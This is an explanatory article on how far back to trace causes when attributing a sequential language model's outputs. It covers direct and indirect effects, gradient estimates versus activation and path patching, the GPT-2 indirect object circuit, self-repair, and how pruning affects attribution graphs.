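# How far back to trace causes when attributing decisions in sequential models

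## What does it mean to trace a decision back through a sequential model?

A sequential model processes or produces a sequence step by step. Examples include recurrent networks, transformer language models, and agents built on language models, which act through software tools over many turns. Attribution means working out how much each earlier part of a model's input or computation contributed to a chosen output, called the target. The target can be a single word, a passage, an answer or an action. Developers use attribution to debug models, and people who oversee models use it to learn what an answer or action was based on.

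Every cause has earlier causes, so an attribution has to stop somewhere. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint review by five research organisations, describe a trace of Gemma-2 (2B), a small language model from Google, as it completes the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The answer comes from internal features (patterns of activity that researchers can interpret as concepts) that promote the word "Austin". Features for Texas activate those features, and the word "Dallas" in the prompt activates the Texas features. The trace also showed shortcuts from Dallas to Austin that bypass Texas. Someone could correctly name the Austin features, the Texas features or the word "Dallas" as the cause of the output, depending on how far back they trace.

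The nodes of such an explanation can be tokens (words or pieces of words), features, components of the model, or whole turns of a conversation. An edge is the influence of one node on another, and a hop is one step backwards along an edge, from effect to cause. "Dallas" is a source, a node that came from outside the model, so a trace through the given record can end there. The Texas features are an intermediate, a node that the model computed from earlier causes, which a longer trace would reach.

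### How the past reaches the present

A recurrent network carries a state, a fixed-size block of numbers, from each step to the next. The recurrent layers of current language models update the state h roughly as h(t) = A(h(t−1)) + w(t), where A transforms the old state and w(t) is the current token's contribution. An input at step 3 can affect the output at step 500 only if its effect on the state lasts through 497 such updates.

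A transformer has no such bottleneck. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti et al., 2024) describes it as a stack of layers that work on every position of the input. Each position has its own running vector, the residual stream, which starts as a representation of the token there and is added to by every layer. A layer's feed-forward block (or MLP) works on one position alone. Only the attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query at the current position, compares it with a key at each position up to that point, turns the matches into weights, and adds a weighted sum of information from those positions to the current stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. A sampling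 step picks one token, which joins the input for the next round.

Many recent models combine the two designs. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) lists Qwen3.5, Granite-4.0-H, Kimi Linear and Nemotron-H among the released families that place a few attention layers among a larger number of recurrent ones, so questions once asked about older recurrent networks apply again to current language models. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (Lee, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested how much each route contributes in Qwen3.5-4B, which has 24 recurrent and 8 attention layers, by closing one route at a time between a text and a question about it. The model answered 30.2% of questions correctly with both routes open, 20.2% when only attention could reach back to the text, and 5.1% when only the recurrent state could. Attention contributed more, but a trace that followed only attention would have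 missed the recurrent route, without which the model lost a third of its accuracy. Such a trace would have missed the most on answers the model had to infer, since attention alone preserved 46% of full accuracy when the answer did not appear word for word in the text, compared with 63% when it did.

A cause can be many layers below its effect at the same position, many positions back in the input, or many steps back in text the model generated. Generated text is easy to misjudge because each token enters the next step exactly as the user's words do, even though it is an intermediate result with causes in everything that came before it.

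Distance along the sequence and distance in hops are separate quantities. An attention head can fetch information from ten thousand positions back in a single hop, while a recurrent layer needs ten thousand updates to carry it that far. A cause at the same position may also lie thirty layers down. The number of paths also grows quickly with depth. Ferrando and colleagues expand a toy transformer with two layers, each with one simplified attention head, and get four paths from input to output, because information can go through or around each layer. By that count, every further layer doubles the total, and 32 layers would give more than four billion paths, too many for anyone to read in an explanation.

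### Direct, indirect and total effect

In most sciences the causal graph is a hypothesis, but in a neural network it is known exactly because it is the graph of the computation, as *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) notes. Inputs have no incoming edges, and every other value is determined by its parents and can be traced back to some input. Researchers can set any value and recompute whatever depends on it.

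This makes it possible to apply definitions that Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gave for causal models in general. Suppose a cause changes from an old value x₀ to a new value x₁. Let M(x) stand for the values that the intermediates take when the cause is x, and let Y(x, M) be the resulting target. Then:

- the total effect is Y(x₁, M(x₁)) − Y(x₀, M(x₀)): change the cause and let everything after it respond;
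- the direct effect is Y(x₁, M(x₀)) − Y(x₀, M(x₀)): change the cause but keep the intermediates at their old values;
- the indirect effect is Y(x₀, M(x₁)) − Y(x₀, M(x₀)): leave the cause alone and give the intermediates the values they would have taken had it changed.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied these quantities to language models in a study of gender bias. After "The nurse said that", their model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They measured the total effect as the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. The direct effect with respect to a neuron is the proportional change when "man" replaces "nurse" but the neuron keeps its "nurse" value. The indirect effect is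 the change when the prompt keeps "nurse" but the neuron takes its "man" value.

Direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear models, as Pearl shows, but they may not in non-linear ones. He imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. If the patient gets the drug while aspirin is kept at its untreated level of zero, nothing happens, so the direct effect is zero. If the patient gets the aspirin without the drug, and aspirin alone does nothing, the indirect effect is also zero. Yet the total effect is a cure. In the gender-bias study, the direct and indirect effects did add up to nearly the total, which surprised Vig and colleagues because the model is so non-linear. That finding covers only one behaviour, so it hardly justifies adding effects up in general.

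The total effect can also be smaller than the direct effect. McGrath and colleagues replaced the outputs of single layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts. When they disabled an attention layer in the middle of the network, a later attention layer often became more influential, and feed-forward blocks that normally suppress the leading answer suppressed it less. Together these changes made up for about 70% of the loss. Zeng and colleagues found similar compensation in Qwen3.5-9B, using prompts that listed eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and asked for the value of one key. Removing the recurrent block that normally steers the lookup cut one attention layer's weight on the right entry from 0.83 to 0.06, but the model still answered every prompt correctly because later attention layers recovered the answer. A component can therefore have a small total effect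 even if it contributed substantially to the answer in the undisturbed run.

A component's effect also depends on its depth in the network. In experiments by McGrath and colleagues, early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, while the last layers' effects were almost entirely direct. The architecture partly explains this, because only components at the final position can act on the output directly, and anything at an earlier position must pass through at least one attention head. An explanation confined to direct effects will therefore favour the last steps of the computation, whatever the prompt.

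Whether an edge is "direct" also depends on which components are chosen as nodes. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) counts an edge between two features as direct even though it may sum over many routes through attention heads, because the heads are not nodes in its attribution graphs. If the heads were nodes, one hop would become several. A limit of three hops therefore means little without knowing what the nodes are.

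Pearl's examples suggest that which effect to measure depends on the question being asked. A court hearing a discrimination case needs the direct effect, because it asks whether the employer would have acted the same way had the applicant's sex been different and all else equal. A health authority that wants to know whether a drug helps a population, given its existing aspirin habits, needs the total effect.

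### Intervening and taking slopes

All of these definitions describe interventions, in which we change something, rerun the model and compare the results. Inside a network, the usual intervention is patching, which replaces an internal value with its value from a run on another input. Patching measures the effect of the chosen change on the model itself, but it takes a separate run for each component, and a large model has many components.

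Gradient evidence takes less computation than running interventions. A gradient is the local slope of the output with respect to an internal value, and one backward pass through the network computes the slopes for all components at once. Multiplying each slope by the size of the proposed change estimates the effect the intervention would have had.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a simple example of how the gradient estimate can fail. Take f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. Moving x from 0 to 2 changes the output by 1, but the slope at x = 2 is 0, so the gradient attributes none of that change to x. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope along the path from 0 to 2 and multiplies it by the distance. The average slope is ½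 and the distance is 2, which gives the full change of 1. The example also shows that an attribution needs a baseline, because x = 2 changes the output relative to x = 0 but not relative to x = 1.5.

In real models, the accuracy of gradient estimates varies widely. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared these estimates with actual interventions on fourteen model-task pairs. For the five most influential components, the average error ran from about 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. One attention head in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, ranked 7th by intervention but 27th by gradient, so a researcher who kept the top twenty heads by gradient would have discarded it. Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the change, and little to the component itself. Correcting for that response requires one more backward pass and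 reduced the error in their best case from 7.4% to 0.6%, though it helped only slightly on most factual-recall tasks.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) reports a starker failure. For the outputs of feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 Large, on a task where the model must work out which of two people receives an object, gradient estimates correlated with intervention results at only 0.006. Changing the rules of the backward pass raised the correlation to 0.956, even though several of the new rules treat attention weights and scaling factors as constants, while the interventions used for comparison let both respond. Holding part of a model constant can apparently make an estimate more accurate, although it can also hide effects that pass through that part. In practice, researchers screen with gradients and run interventions only on a short list, so a screening error can end a trace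 before anyone tests it.

### Where explanations stop

Some stopping points are deliberate and others come with the method or the data. The main ones are these.

- A cap on hops. The trace goes back one, two or five edges from the target and no further. This cap is the truncation depth of the explanation.
- A time window, which is a truncation depth measured along the sequence. Only the last fifty steps of a signal count, say, or the last three turns of a conversation.
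- A pruning threshold, the cut-off below which the analyst drops nodes or edges for their small influence. With their default settings Ameisen and colleagues cut the number of nodes about tenfold and lose about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains.
- A component held fixed, meaning that it may not respond when an earlier cause changes. The same graphs freeze attention patterns. When the model forms an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" appears to have minimal influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by shaping where attention goes, which the method leaves out.
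- The edge of the record. A user's message ends a trace because the record holds nothing about why the user wrote it. A log that begins halfway through a conversation has such an edge in the wrong place, and makes an intermediate look like a source.

Holding attention patterns fixed during a trace is especially questionable in hybrid models. When Zeng and colleagues copied the steering block's output from a prompt about one key into a prompt about another, Qwen3.5-9B returned the copied key's value in 97% to 99% of cases. The block formed the query that attention used, so a trace that treats the attention pattern as fixed has no edge that represents this influence.

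A trace can also end inside a model because the method cannot describe part of the computation. Attribution graphs represent the part that their features fail to reproduce as error nodes, which have no incoming edges and so cannot be traced further back. Lindsey and colleagues concede that in many cases error nodes are so common that they prevent a trace from reaching the important circuits.

### A worked example

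An invented example shows how the stopping point affects an attribution. It has an early input S, a late input L, two intermediates M1 and M2, and a target Y. Y is attributed 0.7 to M2, 0.2 to M1 and 0.1 directly to L. M2 is attributed 0.8 to M1 and 0.2 to L, and M1 is attributed entirely to S. The unresolved share is the part of Y's attribution that is still assigned to intermediates when the trace stops.

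| Hops followed | Early input S | Late input L | Unresolved share | Leading source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 (M2 0.70, M1 0.20) | L |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.56 (all on M1) | L |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.00 | S |

At the second hop, M2's 0.70 splits into 0.56 for M1 and 0.14 for L, which raises L to 0.24, while the 0.20 already on M1 passes to S. Someone who stopped here would report L as the largest source. At the third hop, the remaining 0.56 also passes to S, which then leads L by 0.76 to 0.24. The share still unresolved after two hops was more than enough to overturn L's lead of 0.04, but a list of sources alone would not have shown this.

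Other stopping points distort the same graph in other ways. Holding M1 fixed removes S, because every path from S runs through M1, and leaves L as the only source. Dropping every edge weaker than 0.25 removes L instead and leaves only the chain from S through M1 and M2 to Y, so S receives 0.56. The example is also simpler than real models, in which influences can be negative and can combine as the drug and the aspirin do, so fixed shares like these may not exist.

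How far back to trace depends on the question, so three hops isn't always the right depth. An engineer who suspects a fault in M2 can stop after one hop, which attributes 0.70 of the output to that component. Someone who has to identify the outside input that contributed most to the output needs all three hops.

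## How does path patching follow a cause back through the layers?

The worked example gave every edge's share in advance, but in a real model researchers have to measure these influences. The simplest way is activation patching. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda demonstrates it on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, using two prompts that differ in one word. In the clean prompt, John and Mary go to a shop and John hands over a bag, so the next name should be "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary hands it over, so the answer is "John". Nanda records the internal values of the clean run, then runs the corrupted prompt with one of those values copied in. If the logit for "Mary" rises relative to the logit for "John", the copied value carries information about which name is correct. He copies in the residual stream at one layer and position at a time, and finds this information at the giver's name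 in the early layers and at the last word after layers 7 and 8.

Activation patching locates information but does not reveal the route it takes. Every later component can respond to the patched value, so the method measures a total effect. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) introduced path patching to measure how much one attention head (the sender) affects another component (the receiver) without passing through any other head.

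1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a second prompt, and record every head's output in both runs.
2. Run the original prompt again. Give the sender its output from the second prompt and hold all other heads at their original outputs.
3. Record the input that reaches the receiver in this run. Any change in it came from the sender.
4. Run the original prompt once more with only that recorded input put in place, and let everything after the receiver respond.
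5. Compare the answer's score with its score in the undisturbed run.

Feed-forward blocks and normalisation steps may respond throughout, so "direct" here means "through no other head".

The choice of the second prompt limits what path patching can explain. Wang and colleagues kept the sentence frame and put in three unrelated names, which removes the information about who should receive the object. The next word should still be a name in both prompts, so whatever makes the model produce a name at all is the same in both runs. Tracing further back through the layers won't reveal it.

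### The indirect object circuit, one hop at a time

Wang and colleagues invented path patching to study how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and this is still its best-known use. The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56. To trace the cause backwards, the researchers first looked for attention heads that act directly on the output, then made those heads the receivers and looked for the heads that act on them.

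At the first hop, patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the gap most (the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero). They attend mainly to "Mary" and raise the score of whichever name they attend to, so Wang and colleagues call them name mover heads. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the score of the right answer. Someone who stopped here would report that the model copies a name from earlier in the sentence, which is true but would also be true if the model had answered "John".

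A head can be influenced through its query, its keys or its values. To find out why the name movers attend to "Mary", Wang and colleagues followed only the query. They reasoned that the values merely copy the name, and that "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to hold much that is specific to the task. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 had a strong effect on the query. These heads attend from the last word to the second "John" and reduce the name movers' attention to the first "John". If the trace stopped here, the explanation would be that the model answers "Mary" because these heads steer it away from "John". That would not explain why the model avoids "John". It might avoid the most recent name, for instance, or the subject of the last clause.

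In the third hop, Wang and colleagues traced the values of the steering heads to four heads that act at the second "John". Two of them attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. The other two are induction heads, which normally continue a repeated sequence (after A B … A, they raise the score of B), and they attend to the word just after the first "John". Together, the four heads supply the position of the earlier mention. Patching the steering heads themselves had reduced the gap by a certain amount. Replacing the four heads' output with output from sentences in which that position had changed produced at least 88% of that reduction, while changing the names but keeping the positions produced less than 8% of it. The explanation is now that "John" occurs twice, so the model avoids it and copies the other name. This is the first of the three explanations to tie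 the answer to a fact about the prompt.

One branch goes back another hop, because the induction heads depend on heads 2.2 and 4.11, which mark each word with the word before it. The longest chain therefore takes four hops and goes from layers 9 and 10 back to layers 2 and 4.

The third hop also supports a prediction that the first does not. If the model rules out repeated names, repeating "Mary" should make it choose the wrong name more often. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model then ranked the wrong name higher in 23% of cases, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead. They concede that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit, though someone who knew only that the model copies names would have had little reason to try them.

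### How much of the behaviour the traced paths explain

The full circuit has 26 heads and keeps 87% of the original gap between the names when every other head is set to its average output. The explanation is less complete than this figure suggests. Wang and colleagues also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the whole model differently, and found some for which the results differed by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the original gap. They did not trace the feed-forward blocks, although the model cannot do the task without the ones after the first layer.

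Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found the same chain in the larger GPT-2 medium, except that the counterpart of the heads that push against the right answer helps the model. This head attends only to the second mention of the subject and lowers that name's score, and it had the largest effect of any head. They also found that 25 of the 32 most important heads (78%) are used in a different task as well, naming the colour of an object. The chain therefore isn't specific to one model or one sentence pattern, although both models belong to the same family.

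A trace can include the right components and still leave most of an effect unexplained. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to test a whole set of paths at once. The test gives each path through the network its own input, using the real text for paths that are important according to the explanation and unrelated text for all the others. If the explanation is complete, the model's loss (its prediction error) stays the same on every example.

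They tried this on induction heads in a model with two attention layers and no feed-forward blocks. In the standard account, a first-layer head marks each word with its predecessor, and an induction head then finds the mark that matches the current word. The paths in that account explained 28.2% of the induction heads' effect. Adding paths in which other first-layer heads pass on information about the same words raised the figure to 48.6%, which still left more than half of the effect unexplained, even though no path in this model passes through more than two attention heads.

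Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, object that path patching still alters single nodes or edges, and so cannot isolate a path that runs through a feed-forward block. Such a block mixes its inputs non-linearly, so a change meant for one path disturbs the others that share the block. Their method splits each layer into parts that add up exactly to the original output. On the indirect object task, it gave the same nesting as the original trace, in which the paths for steering contain those for induction, which contain those for marking the previous word.

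### Cheaper ways to search

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that a manual search takes a lot of labour and depends on which components the researcher chooses to test. Testing every edge takes a lot of computation, because each one needs its own intervention. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small when the nodes are heads and feed-forward blocks. Automatic edge search, of which ACDC is the standard example, still intervenes on the edges, but a program discards those whose effect is below a threshold.

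Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of the interventions, with two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together. For a model with 48 layers and a prompt of 100 tokens, Nanda estimates that scoring every head at every position this way takes about 30,000 times less compute than patching each one. In his tests, the gradient estimates were decent for small changes, such as the output of one head, but bad for large ones, such as a whole residual stream.

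Edge attribution patching does the same for edges. For an edge from node u to node v, the score is

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input. Like any single slope, this score misses an effect where the loss is flat at the clean prompt, so Hanna and colleagues borrow integrated gradients and average the slope over five blends of the two prompts. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits preserved the model's behaviour as well as those from the plain version or better. Both versions overlapped heavily with circuits found by intervention, so a high overlap with a known circuit does not guarantee that a new one works.

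An error in these scores can remove the earliest step from a trace. The head that Zhang and Wang ranked 27th by gradient and 7th by intervention is 4.11, at the last hop back through the indirect object circuit. (They call it a duplicate-token head, but Wang and colleagues identified it as one that marks the previous word.) The gradient underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4, and Zhang and Wang's correction raised it only to 12th. The error would have removed this step from the trace, although one head is not enough evidence that gradients generally underestimate distant causes.

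Some search programs are designed to favour nearby causes. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) speeds up path patching by first running two pruning methods and discarding the heads that neither keeps. One is an ordinary pruning method, and the other favours heads that respond differently to the clean and corrupted prompts. This shrinks the search by 56% on average and reduces the computation by 60% to 93%. Path patching then sets a stricter threshold for senders in early layers. With 12 heads per layer and the loosest setting, the effect of a head in layer 11 has to exceed the average by about 1.17 standard deviations, while that of a head in layer 1 has to exceed it by about 1.58. The search also stops at any receiver for which no sender scores above a fixed minimum. Both rules keep out weak and spurious edges, but they also make an early head's absence from the result weaker evidence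 that it has no effect than a late head's absence would be.

### Adding up scores over positions

Many automatic methods give each edge a single score by adding up its effects at every position in the input. Suppose an edge has an effect of +100 at one word and −98 at another. Its total is 2, so it ranks below an edge with an effect of 1 at each of ten words, even though it has the strongest effect in the input. Summing can also exaggerate small effects, because an edge with a small effect at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

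Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured both problems on the indirect object task. They ranked the edges of GPT-2 small once with cancellation and once without, and compared the top 1% of each ranking. The two lists differed in 17.1% of their edges, while lists made by the same method from different data samples differed in only 3.9%. For exaggeration, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

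They address this by scoring every edge separately at each position, including the edges by which a head reads queries, keys and values across positions. This is simple when all prompts have the same length. When lengths vary, they divide each prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject, and they show that a language model can produce the labels. On a task about completing a range of years, position-aware circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than the older kind and preserved the model's behaviour about as well. Position-aware circuits also record where in the input an influence acts, which is necessary for tracing a cause back to a particular word.

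### When other components make up for a removed one

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name mover heads at once, the gap between the names fell by only 5%, though they had expected the circuit to fail. They repeated the search on the damaged model and found other heads now writing the right name, eight of which they called backup name movers. This compensation is called self-repair, and McGrath and colleagues later found it between whole layers.

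Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair as the difference between a head's direct effect on the correct word's logit and the drop in that logit when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for 0.3. They found self-repair on ordinary text in several model families. It was rarely complete, and it varied so much between individual words that no fixed correction would work. Perhaps 30% of it came from normalisation, because removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream and the model then scales up what remains.

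Researchers disagree about what causes the rest. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network, but McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that no backup switches on. Suppose a head adds 3 to a score and a later component always subtracts a third of what the head adds. Together they add 2. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 2 instead of 3, and the later component seems to have repaired a third of the damage.

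To test this, Ahmad and colleagues weakened a signal in steps instead of deleting it. The response of a backup that switches on should stay level and then jump, whereas a counterweight that is always active should respond linearly. In four models judging whether statements were true, 68 of 81 later components had a reliable slope, and 52 of those worked against the signal. In the indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights. Results from the original study suggest the same thing. After the name movers were removed, the two heads that push against the right answer pushed less, and one began to support it.

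Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, take the older view that backups are dormant. They prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement of it in the intact model, though they don't show that this is common. The disagreement matters for tracing because a trace that keeps opposing edges can include a counterweight, which already acts in the intact model, but a dormant backup would appear only after an intervention.

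Two remedies help whichever account is right. Path patching avoids much of the problem at the first hop because it holds the other heads fixed, so backups can't respond. From the second hop on, everything after the receiver responds again, and compensation can hide a cause. The other remedy is to test components jointly. Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers already removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. This ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score taken from the intact model. Adding the heads found this way to an incomplete circuit roughly halved its mismatch with the full model, from 0.47 to 0.24. Someone must supply the main heads first, so the method can only extend an existing trace.

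### How many layers a trace has to cross

The indirect object circuit is small and comes from an old model. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) studied general text in ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Its method starts at the last position in the last layer, works backwards by always adding the largest available edge, and checks how well the edges collected so far reproduce the model's output. With fewer than 0.01% of the edges, the trace consists almost entirely of final layers and reproduces the output badly. At about 0.1%, it recovers the model's most likely next token, and by then early and early-middle layers supply most of the edges (80% in Qwen3-14B). At 1%, it recovers 40% to 60% of the probability that the model spreads over possible tokens. Edges added after that come mostly from later layers, and each one changes little.

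A backward search that ends too early therefore finds the layers that refine an answer but misses those that produce it. Even the small core is large by human standards. For a 32-layer model reading 100 tokens, it contains about 5,000 edges, or 0.1% of the roughly five million in this scheme. Kervadec and colleagues rank edges by the size of the signal they carry, which is not a causal measure, so a better ranking might find a smaller core.

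Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, also found that the second half of a network mostly refines the prediction for the current token. In their results, deeper models spread the same kinds of computation over more layers rather than adding new kinds. A limit of ten layers would therefore cover less of the computation in a deep model than in a shallow one. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that the share of layers doing substantial work stays about the same as models grow and hardly changes between simple sentence completion and competition mathematics. Kervadec and colleagues, however, found that uncertain predictions and rare words need more edges. Harder predictions may therefore require a wider trace through each layer but not a longer one.

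The same study found no significant increase in effective depth when it compared ordinary models with versions trained to reason at length before answering. If reasoning models do not use more of their layers, their extra steps are probably in the text they write, and a trace confined to a single forward pass will miss them, however many layers it crosses.

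## What do attribution graphs keep, and what do they leave out?

Path patching can show that one attention head affects another, but a single head may have several functions, so knowing which head is involved explains little. Attribution graphs break the computation into smaller units called features, which serve as the graph's nodes. Each graph explains one output on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues introduced the current form of the method at Anthropic in March 2025. They tested it on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

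### How the method builds a graph

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the feed-forward blocks of the model under study. At each layer ℓ it reads the residual stream x and computes how active each feature is. The features then add up to an estimate ŷ of the feed-forward block's output:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) · a(1) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

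JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The second line makes the transcoder "cross-layer", because a feature from layer 1 contributes to every later block as well as its own. Training penalises both the gap between ŷ and the block's real output and feature activity, so that only a few features are active at once. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The one for Haiku has 30 million features and an error of 21.7%.

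Sharing features across layers shortens the trace. Models often amplify one concept over many layers, and because each feature in a per-layer transcoder writes only to its own layer, every repetition adds a node to the graph. On the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a per-layer graph contained a seven-hop path consisting entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in layer 1. The average path from prompt to output was 3.7 hops with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with cross-layer ones. A shorter path has fewer links that can go missing. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph cannot show. If the original model does work that way, the cross-layer graph is easier to read but misrepresents the steps the model takes.

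Replacing the feed-forward blocks with the transcoder gives a replacement model. When it runs on its own, errors build up from layer to layer, and its most likely next token matches that of the 18-layer model on only about half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues chose prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident. To correct the errors, they build a local replacement model for each prompt, adding the reconstruction errors back in as constants and freezing the attention patterns and normalisation scaling factors at their values from the original run. The local model reproduces the original output exactly on that prompt, but it does so by construction, so the match is no evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way.

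With those parts frozen, the influence of one feature on the input of another is linear. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) adds up all the routes between them that pass through no other feature. A source with activation 3 and a weight of 0.2 contributes 0.6. The incoming edges of a feature add up to its total input before the threshold, so the graph accounts for all of it. Besides features, the graph has nodes for the prompt tokens, for the possible output tokens and for the reconstruction errors.

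### Adding up paths of every length

An edge covers only a direct effect. To rank more distant causes, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total for the node it enters, so that every node's incoming edges sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix A. Its entry for t and s is the share of t's input that comes from s. Multiplying A by itself gives the shares that arrive over exactly two hops, A³ gives those over three, and the total influence is

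B = A + A² + A³ + …

Every edge runs forward through the model, so no path can be longer than some number of hops n, and Aⁿ⁺¹ is zero. It follows that

(I − A)(I + A + A² + … + Aⁿ) = I − Aⁿ⁺¹ = I

The second bracket is therefore the inverse of (I − A), which gives B = (I − A)⁻¹ − I. A single matrix inversion adds up all the paths without listing them. The same sum works for any graph without loops, including one whose nodes are pieces of a model's written reasoning.

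Cutting the series after k terms drops every path of more than k hops. The lost part is Aᵏ⁺¹ + Aᵏ⁺² + …, which equals AᵏB. In the earlier worked example, cutting the series after two terms loses the 0.56 that makes S the leading source.

Because the weights are absolute, opposing influences do not cancel. Suppose a feature receives +10 from one source and −9 from another. Its net input is 1, but the two sources get shares of 0.53 and 0.47. This keeps in the graph a strong suppressor that a signed total could hide. But a word can also score highly if it promotes the answer along one path and suppresses it equally along another, even though removing the word would change nothing. Readers have to check the signed edges to tell whether a cause promoted or suppressed an output.

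Adding up all paths may also favour early tokens, which have more routes to the end of the text. *RIFT* (2026) compared ways of scoring tokens in graphs built from attention weights. Scores that summed all paths mostly reflected how early a token appeared, while scores based on a single strong path agreed better with experiments that replaced the token. The result may not carry over to graphs of features or to prompts longer than the 307-token maximum tested, but it is still a reason for caution when an attribution graph gives most of the credit to the opening words of a prompt.

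### What pruning removes

The attribution graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues first rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the highest-ranked ones until these account for about 80% of the total influence. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target's influence, and keep the highest-scoring edges until these make up about 98% of the total score. This typically leaves one edge in 500.

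They also show what happens at other thresholds for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG".

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines completeness as the share of each node's input that comes from features or prompt tokens rather than error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the output. Pruned nodes count as errors too. The first cut in the table, from 236 nodes to 137, lowers completeness by only 0.04. The next cut, to the default, lowers it by 0.13, and halving the graph again lowers it by another 0.12. A reader who can follow 137 nodes therefore gets a much fuller explanation than the default offers. Ameisen and colleagues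 call their thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep the graphs readable.

A cumulative threshold keeps the strongest causes first and drops the weakest. Suppose an output depends equally on two features, and each of these depends equally on twenty others. The two nearby features have an influence of 0.5 each and the forty distant ones 0.025 each, so the two groups have equal total influence. A threshold of 80% keeps both nearby features but drops sixteen of the distant ones. Influence that spreads across many features as the trace goes back is therefore more likely to be dropped than influence that stays concentrated in a few.

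Completeness can also make a long trace look better than it is, because it scores each node separately. If a fifth of the input at every node comes from errors, completeness is 0.80, but only 64% of the influence can be followed back two hops and 51% three hops. The replacement score is stricter and a better guide for tracing an output back to the prompt, because it measures the share of influence between them that travels only through features. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", cross-layer transcoders scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement. Per-layer transcoders scored almost as high on completeness, at 0.78, but only 0.37 on replacement. Longer paths probably explain most of the gap in replacement scores, since influence can pass through an error at each extra hop.

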